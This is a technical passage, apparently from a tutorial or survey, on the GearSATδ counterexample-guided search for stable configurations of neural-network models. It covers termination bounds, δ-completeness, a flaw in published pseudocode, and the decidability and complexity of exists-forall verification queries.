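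The choice of counterexample affects the number of rounds. Any counterexample is logically sufficient, but one close to the other bad candidates excludes more of them. In the first round, the solver could have returned 1.74 instead of 1.5, since the output at 1.74 is 4.8. The lemma would then have excluded everything from 1.14 to 2.34, including all the candidates on the spike, making the second round unnecessary.

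### A search that ends in "no"

With a threshold of 7, the only candidates lie between 1.85 and 2.15. The solver again proposes p = 2 and finds the counterexample 1.5, so the first lemma excludes everything from 0.9 to 2.1. Suppose the next candidate is p = 2.15, where the output is exactly 7. Its region extends to 2.65, where the output is 0, so the second lemma excludes everything from 2.05 to 3.25.

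The solver now has to find a p that satisfies three conditions:

f(p) ≥ 7, |p − 1.5| > 0.6 and |p − 2.65| > 0.6.

No such p exists, so the procedure returns "no" after five calls. The two lemmas cover only the range from 0.9 to 3.25, but the output is below 7 everywhere else, so the first condition already excludes those configurations. This step relies on θ being reflexive.

With a threshold of 12, the procedure needs only one call because there is no initial candidate. The Intel experiments often ended this way. Brauße and colleagues raised the threshold in steps of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, until they found no stable configuration or reached 0.9. In one of the receiver data sets, the search ended in "no" for 11 of the 16 combinations of channel and byte. Nine of these searches produced no counterexamples, but proving that there were no candidates still took about 54 to 255 seconds.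 The other two produced 134 and 2,056 counterexamples before ending.

Their program considered only candidates whose output at the centre exceeded the threshold by at least 0.05, which is slightly stricter than the procedure requires. A negative answer therefore proves less. Suppose the example network has a threshold of 6 and the output at the centre has to be at least 7. Only points on the spike can then be candidates, and with a radius of 0.5 all of them fail. The program would find nothing, although p = 7 is stable for a threshold of 6. The result proves only that no configuration is stable for a threshold of 7. Brauße and colleagues accordingly claimed only the weaker bound.

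### Why the formula stays small

The lemmas contain only the knobs and fixed numbers. Once the solver has found the counterexample 1.5, the network's output there is known, so the lemma |p − 1.5| > 0.6 needs no variables for hidden units. With k knobs and a box-shaped region, a lemma requires at least one knob to differ from its value in the counterexample by more than its permitted error plus δ, so at least one of 2k simple inequalities must hold. However many rounds the search takes, step 1 uses one encoding of the network plus the list of lemmas, and step 2 uses one encoding with the knobs confined to the region.

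The usual CEGIS loop makes the formula grow much faster. If the counterexample is an input x = 4, the loop adds the requirement that the network give an acceptable output for p and x = 4. Because p is still a variable, the solver cannot evaluate the network and needs another copy of it, with separate variables for all the hidden units. After 100 counterexamples, an Intel network with 21 ReLU units would need 2,100 additional units. The earlier example with demands avoided these copies only because x appeared outside the network, in the comparison f(p) ≥ x.

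However, a copy of the network can exclude far more configurations than a lemma. With a threshold of 5, the counterexample 1.5 for the candidate p = 2 is an error of −0.5, which every stable configuration has to tolerate. The solver could therefore add the requirement f(p − 0.5) ≥ 5, which requires a second copy of the network. Together with f(p) ≥ 5, this leaves only the point 2.25 and the interval from 6⅓ to 8⅙. Adding the requirement for the opposite error, f(p + 0.5) ≥ 5, leaves the interval from 6⅓ to 7⅔, which contains exactly the stable configurations. The GearSATδ lemma for the same counterexample excludes only the interval from 0.9 to 2.1.

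An error of −0.5 applies to every configuration, but the fixed point 1.5 matters only to configurations whose regions contain it. Inputs and schedules differ similarly in program synthesis, where an ordinary input applies to every program. GearSATδ therefore gets less information from each failure, but its individual solver calls are simpler. Brauße and colleagues attribute its performance to lemmas that exclude large regions. However, they compared it with solvers that received the whole quantified formula, and did not test a loop that adds copies of the network.

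The copies have a clear advantage when there is no perturbation. Suppose the receiver's knob p and input x both range from 0 to 10, and |p − x| must again be at most 1. The CEGIS loop may start with p = 0, which fails at x = 10. This adds the requirement |p − 10| ≤ 1, so p must be at least 9. A candidate such as p = 9 then fails at x = 0, which adds |p| ≤ 1. The two requirements contradict each other, so the loop returns "no" after two counterexamples.

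With a stability radius of 0, GearSATδ would need many more rounds, because the counterexample always has the same knob value as the candidate and the lemma excludes only the margin δ on either side. If δ is 0.1, each lemma covers an interval of width 0.2, so covering the range from 0 to 10 takes at least 50 lemmas. If δ is also 0, each lemma excludes a single point. Brauße and colleagues present this point-by-point search as a separate, simpler algorithm. Its answers are correct, but it is not guaranteed to terminate when the domain is infinite. A larger stability region lets GearSATδ exclude more candidates with each counterexample.

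### A mistake in the published pseudocode

The lemmas restrict the centre of a stability region but must not restrict the search for counterexamples, because a perturbed device can still run at a point that would be a bad centre. However, in the pseudocode of their 2022 paper, Brauße and colleagues use the same formula, Fᵢ, to search for both centres and counterexamples. In round i, Fᵢ contains the model and all the lemmas from earlier rounds.

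Read literally, this pseudocode can accept an unstable configuration. In the example network, with a threshold of 5, a radius of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the first candidate might be p = 6. Its region begins at 5.5, where the output is 3, so the lemma excludes every p from 4.9 to 6.1. The next candidate may be p = 6.15, where the output is 6.

The second candidate, p = 6.15, has a region from 5.65 to 6.65. It is not stable, because the output is below 5 from 5.65 up to about 5.83. But these counterexamples all lie between 4.9 and 6.1, a range that the lemma excludes from the search. The solver finds no counterexample in the rest of the region, so the procedure returns p = 6.15. A device set to this value could run at 5.65, where the output is only 3.9.

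The correct search uses the original formula F, without lemmas. It might find the counterexample 5.65, and the new lemma then excludes everything from 5.05 to 6.25. If the solver next proposes 6.3, that candidate fails at 5.8, where the output is 4.8, and the next lemma extends the excluded range to 6.4. A candidate such as 6.5 then passes, since its region runs from 6 to 7.

The mistake is probably notational. In the text of the same paper, Brauße and colleagues correctly describe the search as looking for any point in the region where the output falls below the threshold. The pseudocode in their 2020 paper also leaves the lemmas out of this search, as does the proof that its answers are correct. An engineer who implements the 2022 pseudocode could still miss the error in testing, because it does not affect every run. In the first run for T = 5, for example, the second counterexample was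 2.7, which lies outside the range that the first lemma had excluded. A simple safeguard is to check the returned configuration once more, with a formula that contains no lemmas.

### Finding several configurations

A designer may want more than one stable configuration, for example to find a setting that several devices can share. Brauße and colleagues therefore let the search continue after it finds one. To keep the regions from overlapping, they require each new centre to be more than 2r from every earlier centre. The old lemmas remain valid because finding a stable configuration does not change where the condition fails.

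The number of regions found this way depends on the order in which the solver finds them. In the example with a threshold of 5, the stable configurations lie between 6⅓ and 7⅔. If the solver returns p = 7 first, the next centre must be below 6 or above 8, where there are no stable configurations. If it returns 6.4 first, it can still find a second stable configuration at 7.5. The procedure therefore produces separate regions, but not necessarily as many as possible.

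In the Intel experiments, the work needed to find up to 100 regions per byte varied widely, even within the receiver data set. On channel 1, the program found 100 regions for byte 4 after 16 counterexamples but needed 3,449 counterexamples for byte 3. A formula with a copy of the network for each of those 3,449 counterexamples would have had more than 72,000 ReLU units, although stronger requirements might also have led to fewer counterexamples. Including the attempts at the next threshold, the program made 233 calls to Z3 for byte 4 and 11,211 for byte 3.

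The number of counterexamples does not reliably predict the running time. The 3,449 counterexamples for byte 3 and the checks of its 100 regions took about 22 minutes. In another receiver data set, a search for 100 regions produced only 1,584 counterexamples but took more than seven hours.

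## What a yes or a no guarantees, and why the search terminates

When GearSATδ answers "yes", it gives the designer a configuration that is stable for exactly the radius in the query. A "no" is weaker, because it proves only that no configuration is stable for a slightly larger radius. A configuration that is stable for the queried radius may still exist. Allowing this weaker "no" ensures that the search always ends.

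### Soundness, completeness and termination

A decision procedure is sound if every answer it gives is correct. It terminates if it stops after finitely many steps on every query, and it is complete if it finds the correct answer to every query. A complete procedure therefore always terminates, but a sound one may run forever on some queries without answering.

GearSAT, the version without a tolerance, is sound but not complete, because some of its searches never end. GearSATδ ends every search over a bounded range of knobs, but it is not complete either, because it can answer "no" when a stable configuration exists. Brauße and colleagues rely on a weaker property, δ-completeness. A δ-complete procedure always stops, and it establishes one of two statements:

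- "yes": some configuration is stable for the radius r
- "no": no configuration is stable for the radius r + δ

At least one of these statements is always true, since a configuration that is stable for r + δ is also stable for r. Both are true if some configuration is stable for r but none is stable for r + δ. The procedure may then give either answer, depending on which candidates the solver returns.

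The solver dReal also uses a tolerance called δ, but its "unsatisfiable" answers are exact and its "satisfiable" answers are approximate, as *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) explains.

### Why "yes" is exact

GearSATδ returns "yes" only after its last solver call has proved that the candidate's stability region contains no counterexample. The lemmas and δ affect which candidates the solver finds, but this last call does not use them, so even a badly chosen δ cannot produce a false "yes".

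The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, in which solvers such as Z3 store a number like 6⅓ as a fraction. Rounding errors in faster solvers, or bugs in any solver, can invalidate it. The designer can also lose it by rounding the result. In the example network, with a threshold of 5 and a radius of 0.5, the lowest stable configuration on the plateau is p = 6⅓. If the designer sets the device to 6.33 instead, the region starts at 5.83, where the output is only 4.98. The designer can avoid this by adding the rounding error to r before the search, or by using η to restrict the knob to values the device can be set to.

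### What "no" proves

If the procedure answers "no", then no permitted configuration is stable for the larger radius r + δ. Suppose some permitted configuration p* were stable for r + δ. The condition holds at p*, so the solver can return p* as a candidate unless a lemma excludes it. A lemma excludes p* only if it comes from a counterexample within r + δ of p*. The condition fails at every counterexample, so such a counterexample would mean p* is not stable for r + δ. No lemma can therefore exclude p*, so the procedure cannot run out of candidates and answer "no".

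For a region with a fixed radius, the tolerance adds δ to the radius. Regions of other shapes grow less evenly. For these, a "no" proves that every permitted configuration p has a counterexample in its own region or in that of some point within δ of p. For example, with a relative tolerance of 10% and δ = 0.1, the region around p = 7 runs from 6.3 to 7.7. The regions around the points from 6.9 to 7.1 together cover 6.21 to 7.81, so the region grows by 0.09 at the lower end and 0.11 at the upper end.

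A "no" is exact if the first solver call finds no candidate, because then no configuration meets the condition even without perturbation, so none is stable for any radius. This happens in the example network with a threshold of 12, and it happened in the nine Intel searches that ended in "no" without producing a counterexample.

### A stable configuration that the search misses

The example network shows a possible drawback of the tolerance. Let the radius be 0.95, the tolerance 0.1 and the threshold 5.8. The output is at least 5.8 on the spike from 1.79 to 2.21, and on and around the plateau from about 5.97 to 8.03. A stable region is 1.9 wide, so it just fits in the interval around the plateau. The stable configurations run from about 6.92 to 7.08. At p = 7, for instance, the region runs from 6.05 to 7.95 and the output is 6 throughout.

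One possible search goes as follows:

| Round | Candidate | Its region | Counterexample | Excluded by the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.05 to 2.95 | 1.5 (output 0) | 0.45 to 2.55 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 5.95 to 7.85 | 5.95 (output 5.7) | 4.9 to 7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 6.15 to 8.05 | 8.05 (output 5.7) | 7 to 9.1 |

The first lemma excludes the spike. The other two meet at p = 7 and both exclude it, because 7 is exactly 1.05 away from each of the two counterexamples. No candidate is left, so the procedure answers "no" even though p = 7 is stable. If the solver had proposed p = 7 in the second round, the answer would have been "yes".

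The "no" is still correct for a radius of 1.05, because a region of that radius is 2.1 wide and the stretch with an output of at least 5.8 is only about 2.07 wide. When the region is centered at p = 7, the output falls to 5.7 at both ends.

In their 2022 paper, Brauße and colleagues describe a "no" as proof that the threshold is an upper bound on the best output a configuration can guarantee. Here the threshold is 5.8, but p = 7 guarantees an output of 6. The description is therefore accurate only for the enlarged region.

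### Why the search terminates

Every failed candidate c has a counterexample d within distance r. Any configuration within δ of c is within r + δ of d, so the new lemma excludes it. Every later candidate must therefore be more than δ away from c, which means any two candidates are more than δ apart. A bounded range can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the search must end.

Brauße and colleagues prove in this way that the number of candidates is finite, but they do not calculate it. A bound follows easily from their argument if distance means the largest difference in any one knob, as it does in their experiments. Let there be n knobs, each with a range of length L. Divide each range into ⌈L/δ⌉ intervals of length at most δ, where the brackets mean rounding up. This divides the whole space into small boxes. Two configurations in the same box differ by at most δ in every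 knob, so each box can contain at most one candidate. The search therefore considers at most

⌈L/δ⌉ⁿ

candidates. It makes two solver calls for each of them and one more if it ends in "no".

For the example network, L is 10. With δ = 0.1, there are at most 100 candidates and 201 solver calls. With ten such knobs, the bound is 10²⁰ candidates. At a thousand candidates per second, checking them all would take about three billion years. The proof guarantees that the search ends, but not that it ends in a practical amount of time when there are more than a few knobs.

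The lemmas restrict only the knobs, so the inputs do not add to the exponent. If δ is less than 1, a whole-number knob multiplies the bound by at most the number of values it can take. For example, a knob that ranges from 0 to 20 clock ticks multiplies the bound by at most 21.

Searches usually need far fewer candidates than the bound allows. Each lemma excludes a box with sides of 2(r + δ), which is much larger than the boxes in the proof if δ is small compared with r. The bound covers the worst case, in which the counterexample lies at the edge of the candidate's region and the lemma reaches only δ beyond the candidate on the side away from the counterexample.

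Even when each lemma excludes a large region, the number of lemmas needed can grow exponentially with the number of knobs. With a radius of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, a lemma excludes a box with sides of 1.2. If each knob has a range of length 10, excluding the whole space takes at least nine lemmas for one knob and at least 1.6 billion for ten. The search can require this many if every configuration meets the condition for some input but none meets it for all inputs. More often, the condition at the centre rules out most of the space before the search begins, or the solver finds a stable configuration early. The Intel data sets had between five and eight variables besides the channel and the byte, and the longest of the searches discussed earlier produced a few thousand counterexamples.

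### An endless search without a tolerance

With δ = 0, the search can go on forever even for one knob. Take the example network with a radius of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. The stable configurations lie between 6⅓ and 7⅔, but the solver may approach them from below without ever reaching them:

| Round | Candidate | Counterexample | Output there | Excluded by the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 | 5 to 6 |
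| 2 | 6.167 | 5.667 | 4 | 5.167 to 6.167 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 4.5 | 5.25 to 6.25 |
| 4 | 6.292 | 5.792 | 4.75 | 5.292 to 6.292 |

Each counterexample is the lower end of the candidate's region, so the lemma excludes nothing above the candidate. Each new candidate halves the remaining distance to 6⅓, so there is always another one before that point, and the solver need never try p = 7. Such a run is plausible because solvers often return boundary values.

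With δ = 0.1, the lemmas for the candidates 6, 6.167 and 6.3 together exclude everything from 4.9 to 6.4. Any further candidate on the plateau up to 7⅔ is stable. The lemmas also exclude the stable configurations from 6⅓ to 6.4, but many others remain.

A tolerance is unnecessary if η allows only finitely many configurations. Even with δ = 0, each lemma excludes at least the candidate that failed, so the search must end, and both answers are exact. This helps a designer who has to choose from standard values. If the knob in the 0.95 example can only take multiples of 0.1, the solver has at most 26 candidates. Without a tolerance, the counterexamples 5.95 and 8.05 exclude the values up to 6.9 and from 7.1 upward, so p = 7 remains available. The perturbed values can still lie between the multiples.

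### What the proof assumes

The termination argument works only if the set of candidates is bounded. In the receiver example, the output |p − x| must be at most 1. If p and x can be any real numbers, every p is a candidate because the output is 0 at x = p, but no p works for all inputs. With a radius of 0.5 and δ = 0.1, each lemma excludes an interval of length 1.2. Finitely many such intervals cannot cover the number line, so the search never ends. If x only ranges from 0 to 10, the search terminates even without limits on p, because only values of p from −1 to 11 meet the condition for at least one input. It is still safer to give every knob a finite range.

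The proof also requires the solver to decide every call. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that existential questions about ReLU networks with linear constraints translate into linear real arithmetic, which is decidable, so each such call eventually ends, though it may be slow.

In practice, a solver may return "unknown". If this happens in the search for a candidate, the procedure cannot answer "no". If it happens in the search for a counterexample, the procedure can set the candidate aside, exclude a small neighbourhood around it and continue. A later "yes" is still exact because it depends only on the last solver call, but a later "no" does not cover the excluded neighbourhoods.

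Solvers for nonlinear models may also return a point that only nearly violates the condition. A lemma based on such a point can wrongly exclude good configurations. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (2018) avoids these false counterexamples by requiring violations to exceed the solver's error.

Finally, both answers concern the formula, so the formula has to describe the model exactly. Some encodings deliberately allow more outputs than the model can produce, such as the boxes that Pulina and Tacchella drew around the sigmoid curve. A "yes" from such an encoding still holds for the model, but a "no" may be due to outputs the model never produces. If the encoding leaves out some of the model's outputs, even a "yes" may be wrong. This can happen by accident, for example when someone exports the weights with only three decimal places.

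### When the time runs out

A search that reaches its time limit proves neither answer, but its counterexamples are still valid. Every configuration within distance r of one of them is unstable. In the earlier search with a threshold of 5 and a radius of 0.5, the first two counterexamples were 1.5 and 2.7. If the designer had stopped there, they would have known that no configuration from 1 to 2 or from 2.2 to 3.2 is stable, but nothing about the plateau.

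Many failed candidates are not good evidence that the answer is "no". On the Intel data, the search produced 3,449 counterexamples for one byte but also found 100 stable regions for it.

Brauße and colleagues (2022) searched for the highest achievable threshold on six Intel networks, with a limit of two days per run. All the runs that used only the SMT solver ran out of time. On one network, the solver found 1,376 candidates, refuted 1,375 of them and proved the remaining one stable, which showed that an output of at least 0.80 is achievable. It remained unknown whether a higher threshold was achievable.

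According to the published counts, the solver had settled every candidate when this run stopped, so it was probably searching for the next one. Its completed calls took about 30 and a half hours, so this last call may have run for about 17 hours. It might have returned "no" with a little more time. On another network, the solver found 1,112 candidates but settled only 1,111, so time apparently ran out during the search for a counterexample to the last candidate, which might have been stable.

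Saving the last candidate and all the counterexamples, with the output at each, is therefore useful. Every counterexample remains valid if the designer raises the threshold, but only those whose outputs are still too low remain valid if the designer lowers it. Changing the radius or the tolerance doesn't invalidate a counterexample, but it changes the size of the set that the lemma has to exclude.

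### Choosing the tolerance

A small δ makes a "no" more informative but can lengthen the search. For the query with radius r = 0.95 and a threshold of 5.8, the largest radius at which any configuration is stable is about 1.03, so a mistaken "no" is possible only if r + δ exceeds 1.03. The last two columns give the bound on the number of candidates when the knobs have a range of 10.

| δ | "No" refers to radius | Can the search miss every stable configuration? | One knob | Ten knobs |
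|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | yes | 50 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | yes | 100 | 10²⁰ |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | no | 200 | about 10²³ |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | no | 1,000 | 10³⁰ |

The designer does not know the largest stable radius in advance, so the choice of δ has to depend on r. Engineers rarely know the size of a device's errors exactly. If they estimate r as 0.5 but it could be 0.55, setting δ to 0.05 adds no more uncertainty than the estimate already contains. A tenth of r is therefore a sensible starting point. Making δ much smaller than the uncertainty in r gains little. Halving δ doubles the bound for one knob and multiplies it by 1,024 for ten knobs.

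The same tolerance δ applies to every knob, so the units matter. A δ of 0.1 may be negligible for a resistance in ohms but larger than the whole permitted range of a voltage. Scaling all the knobs to a common range, such as 0 to 1, avoids this problem. With relative regions, δ should be small compared with the narrowest region, which belongs to the configuration closest to zero.

A designer who needs an exact "no" can run the search with radius r − δ instead. A "no" then proves that no configuration is stable for r. A "yes" guarantees stability only for r − δ, but one more solver call can check whether the returned configuration is also stable for r.

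### After a "no"

The designer should first check that the constraints on the knobs are consistent, and then look at the number of counterexamples. If there are no counterexamples, the "no" is exact and a smaller δ cannot change it. Otherwise, the last candidate search is worth repeating with δ set to 0 in all the lemmas. Brauße and colleagues do not describe this check, but it follows from the definition of a lemma. If there is still no candidate, the "no" is exact for the radius r. If the search finds one, the solver can test it for stability.

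In the 0.95 example, this extra call shows that the lemmas without their margins still allow candidates between 6.9 and 7.1. The solver might now return p = 7, which one more call would prove stable, or it might return 6.91, which fails because the output at 5.96 is 5.76. The designer can then continue with a smaller tolerance and keep the old counterexamples. With δ = 0.05, those counterexamples leave only the candidates between 6.95 and 7.05, all of which are stable.

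*Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* gives similar advice for its approximate answer: try again with a smaller δ. This does not always work. With a threshold of 6 and a radius of 1, p = 7 is the only stable configuration of the example network, since its region covers exactly the plateau. No positive δ guarantees that the search will find it. If the designer already suspects that p = 7 works, checking it directly in SMLP's verify mode is better. A configuration with no margin is risky anyway, because the slightest underestimate of the errors makes it unstable.

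If the answer remains "no", the requirement has to change. One option is to lower the threshold, which the 2020 program by Brauße and colleagues did automatically when it found no stable region. The saved counterexamples can help the designer decide how far to lower it. In the 0.95 example, the output at both counterexamples near the plateau was 5.7, only 0.1 below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 5.7 makes p = 7 stable even for the enlarged radius of 1.05, so the search is certain to end in "yes". Reducing the radius to 0.9 would have the same effect, but only a device with smaller errors would justify that change.

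## Decidability, complexity and approximate answers for nonlinear models

GearSATδ is certain to end only if the solver can decide every quantifier-free formula it receives, and whether it can depends on the arithmetic the model uses. A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in it correctly after finitely many steps. Exists-forall questions are decidable for ReLU networks and for polynomial models, though polynomial models require much more computation. For networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, decidability was still an open problem in September 2026, and practical solvers give approximate answers.

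### Linear and polynomial models

ReLU networks, decision trees and random forests need only linear real arithmetic. This theory is decidable even with quantifiers, because quantifier elimination always succeeds. For the example network with a threshold of 5 and a radius of 0.5, the formula

∀p′ ( |p − p′| ≤ 0.5 → f(p′) ≥ 5 )

is equivalent to 6⅓ ≤ p ≤ 7⅔. A stable configuration exists if η permits some value in this interval.

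Exact "yes" and "no" answers are therefore both possible for ReLU networks, and GearSATδ accepts an approximate "no" only so that its own search terminates. The obstacle to exact elimination is the amount of computation it can require. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) note in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that general quantifier elimination has a doubly exponential lower bound even for linear formulas. Doubly exponential growth is like that of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6. This bound applies to formulas whose quantifiers may alternate many times. An exists-forall query is easier because its quantifiers alternate only once.

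Tarski showed in 1948 that the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order is also decidable. This theory covers polynomial models. The best-known practical method, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, cuts the space of all variables into cells in which no polynomial changes sign and tests one point in each cell.

For the model y = 4 − (p − 3)² with a threshold of 3, the condition y ≥ 3 is equivalent to (p − 2)(p − 4) ≤ 0, so the cells are the points 2 and 4, the interval between them and the two outer ranges. With a stability region, the cells lie in the plane of p and p′, and the method must also cut along the lines p′ = p − r and p′ = p + r. The result is 2 + r ≤ p ≤ 4 − r. In the worst case, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

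### Sigmoid and tanh networks

The sigmoid, σ(z) = eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ), and tanh both contain the exponential function. Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers stays decidable when this function is added to it. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that the extended theory is decidable if and only if there is a procedure that can verify every network with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations.

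Translating a network into Tarski's theory of the reals with exponentiation is easy. The equation y = σ(z) becomes (eᶻ + 1)·y = eᶻ, and similar equations replace the other activation functions. The translation also works inside quantifiers, so a decision procedure for the theory would answer exists-forall queries about these networks.

The converse is harder, because a network multiplies variables only by constants, while Tarski's theory contains products of variables. Isac and colleagues obtain products from logarithms. For x between 0 and 1,

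ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x).

A formula can express σ⁻¹(x) by introducing a variable a with σ(a) = x, and tanh⁻¹(x) in the same way. The equation ln(a·b) = ln a + ln b then defines the product of two positive numbers. The term ln(1 + x) comes from NLReLU, which computes ln(R(x) + 1) and is much less common than ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Isac and colleagues could not avoid using it, so verification of networks with only those three functions might be decidable even if Tarski's theory is not. They also report an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

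Tarski's problem is difficult because it requires recognising when an expression is exactly zero. Computing enough digits will show that a nonzero number is not zero, but no finite number of digits can show that a number is zero. Schanuel's conjecture would rule out unexpected algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the theory of the real exponential field is decidable if the conjecture holds, and Berarducci and Gallinaro derived the same result from a simple list of axioms in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026). *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still described decidability as a conjecture.

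Checking properties of models with a sine function can be undecidable. The sine is zero exactly at the multiples of π, so a formula with unbounded variables can use it to pick out the integers. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has an integer solution, so none can decide all formulas with addition, multiplication and sine.

| Model | Exact exists-forall queries | Worst-case cost |
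|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks, trees, forests | decidable | exponential with known methods |
| Polynomial models | decidable | doubly exponential with cylindrical algebraic decomposition |
| Sigmoid and tanh networks | open; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | unknown |
| Models with sine and unbounded variables | undecidable | |

### The difficulty of one solver call

Even where a procedure exists, a single call can take a very long time. It is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input whose output satisfies given linear conditions. This means every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with such certificates.

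In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2024) uses the list of active units as the certificate rather than the input itself, whose exact value might take too many digits to write down. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming takes polynomial time to find a suitable input or show that none exists.

For the hardness half, Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can evaluate this clause:

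1 − R(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The results for all m clauses add up to m if and only if the assignment satisfies the whole formula.

However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause appears to be true, even in a formula that no assignment satisfies. The reduction therefore has to exclude intermediate values, for example by requiring R(½ − a) + R(a − ½) = ½, which holds only for a = 0 and a = 1. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs flaws in both halves of the original proof and shows that one hidden layer is enough to make the problem NP-hard.

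Checking a given configuration for all inputs is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer has a short certificate, the list of active units at a counterexample. Wurm proved in 2024 that local robustness is in the same class when distance is measured by the largest change in any input or by the total change across inputs. The proof does not carry over to Euclidean distance, because a round region makes the constraints nonlinear.

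### The second quantifier

The polynomial hierarchy classifies problems by how often their quantifiers alternate. NP and co-NP form its first level. The class Σ₂ᵖ on the second level contains questions of the form "is there a short string u such that, for every short string v, a quick test of u and v succeeds?" Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding exists-forall sentences of linear real arithmetic is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

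*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) applies this theorem to neural networks. The length of the formula for a ReLU network is proportional to the network's size. The formula's extra variables for hidden units do not add a quantifier alternation, because the inputs determine their values. Exists-forall queries about ReLU networks, including the search for a stable configuration with a box-shaped region, are therefore in Σ₂ᵖ.

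Membership in Σ₂ᵖ gives only an upper bound on the difficulty. Sontag's hardness result concerns arbitrary linear formulas, so it does not show that questions about a network's output are equally hard when the constraints around the network are simple. Wurm proves that one such question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when some inputs are knobs with values from a finite set, such as 0 and 1. The question is whether some setting of the knobs makes the network choose a given class for all values of the other inputs. Wurm wanted to detect backdoors, which are fixed patterns that force a network's decision, but the result also applies when a designer chooses knob values from a grid.

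This matters for counterexample-driven search because each quantifier-free solver call answers an NP question. If polynomially many calls were always enough, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a class near its second level, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. For knobs on a grid, better lemmas could still reduce the number of rounds in many cases, but probably no choice of lemmas can keep it small in all cases.

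Wurm lists hardness for real-valued knobs as an open problem. His reduction uses a network that counts how many of a formula's m clauses are satisfied, and the designer wins if some knob setting keeps this count below m − ½ for all inputs. A knob at ½ makes both "a" and "not a" count as false, so the designer can prevent even the clause "a or not a" from counting, which is impossible when knobs can only be true or false.

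Adding a penalty for intermediate values repairs the reduction, although Wurm's paper does not include this step. For each knob a, the penalty adds K(R(a) − 2R(a − ½) + R(a − 1)) to the count, where K = 8m². This term rises linearly from 0 at a = 0 to K/2 at a = ½, then falls back to 0 at a = 1. If the total stays below m − ½, every knob between 0 and 1 is less than 1/(8m) away from 0 or 1. If some input satisfied all m clauses after the knobs were rounded, the count for that input with the unrounded knobs would still be at least m − ¼, which contradicts the bound of m − ½. The rounded setting therefore solves the original problem, so real-valued knobs are just as hard. The same holds with a sufficiently small stability region, because a good setting of zeros and ones keeps the count at m − 1 or below and leaves room for a small penalty.

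These results assume that the knobs are inputs of the network. If they are weights, the formula multiplies unknowns, so it is no longer linear. Wurm considers weights that can each vary within a tiny interval, as in analog chips. He proves that deciding whether such variations can produce a forbidden output is as hard as solving general systems of polynomial equations and inequalities, even if the network has no nonlinear activation function. His proof requires some weights to appear in two places in the network, and the case without shared weights is open.

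### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm if P ≠ NP, but it does not show that the running time must be exponential. To argue that it must, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed for 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the hypothesis false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The proof came with a version checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Fortnow (2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*).

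The NP-hardness of network verification does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it still stands. A running time of 2^√n, for example, would contradict the hypothesis but still outgrow every polynomial. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) also notes that the result does not establish that P equals NP. However, a theorem that every verifier needs exponential time "unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails" no longer proves anything about verifiers. Its conclusion may still be true but needs a different proof.

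The new 3-SAT algorithms do not automatically speed up verification either. Translating a network into 3-SAT requires encoding its arithmetic bit by bit, which can take far more variables than the network has units. So even an algorithm whose running time grows less than exponentially with the number of variables may be slower than trying every combination of active and inactive units.

### Answers with a tolerance

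Numerical methods can calculate exponentials and sines to any desired accuracy, but cannot always tell whether a value is exactly zero. In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) therefore change the question. For a formula with bounded variables and a tolerance δ, a δ-complete procedure always stops with one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable": the formula has no solution
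- "δ-satisfiable": the δ-weakening of the formula has a solution

The δ-weakening relaxes every constraint by δ. For example, x² + 0.001 = 0 has no real solution, but with δ = 0.01 it becomes |x² + 0.001| ≤ 0.01, which x = 0 satisfies. The procedure may therefore return "δ-satisfiable". With δ = 0.0001, it must return "unsatisfiable".

The tolerance applies to each constraint separately, so the error in the output depends on how the model is written. If the example network has one equation for its output and separate equations for its hidden units, each hidden value can be off by δ or more. The absolute values of the output weights add up to 104, so with δ = 0.01 the output can be wrong by more than 1. Writing the whole network as a single expression limits the error to δ.

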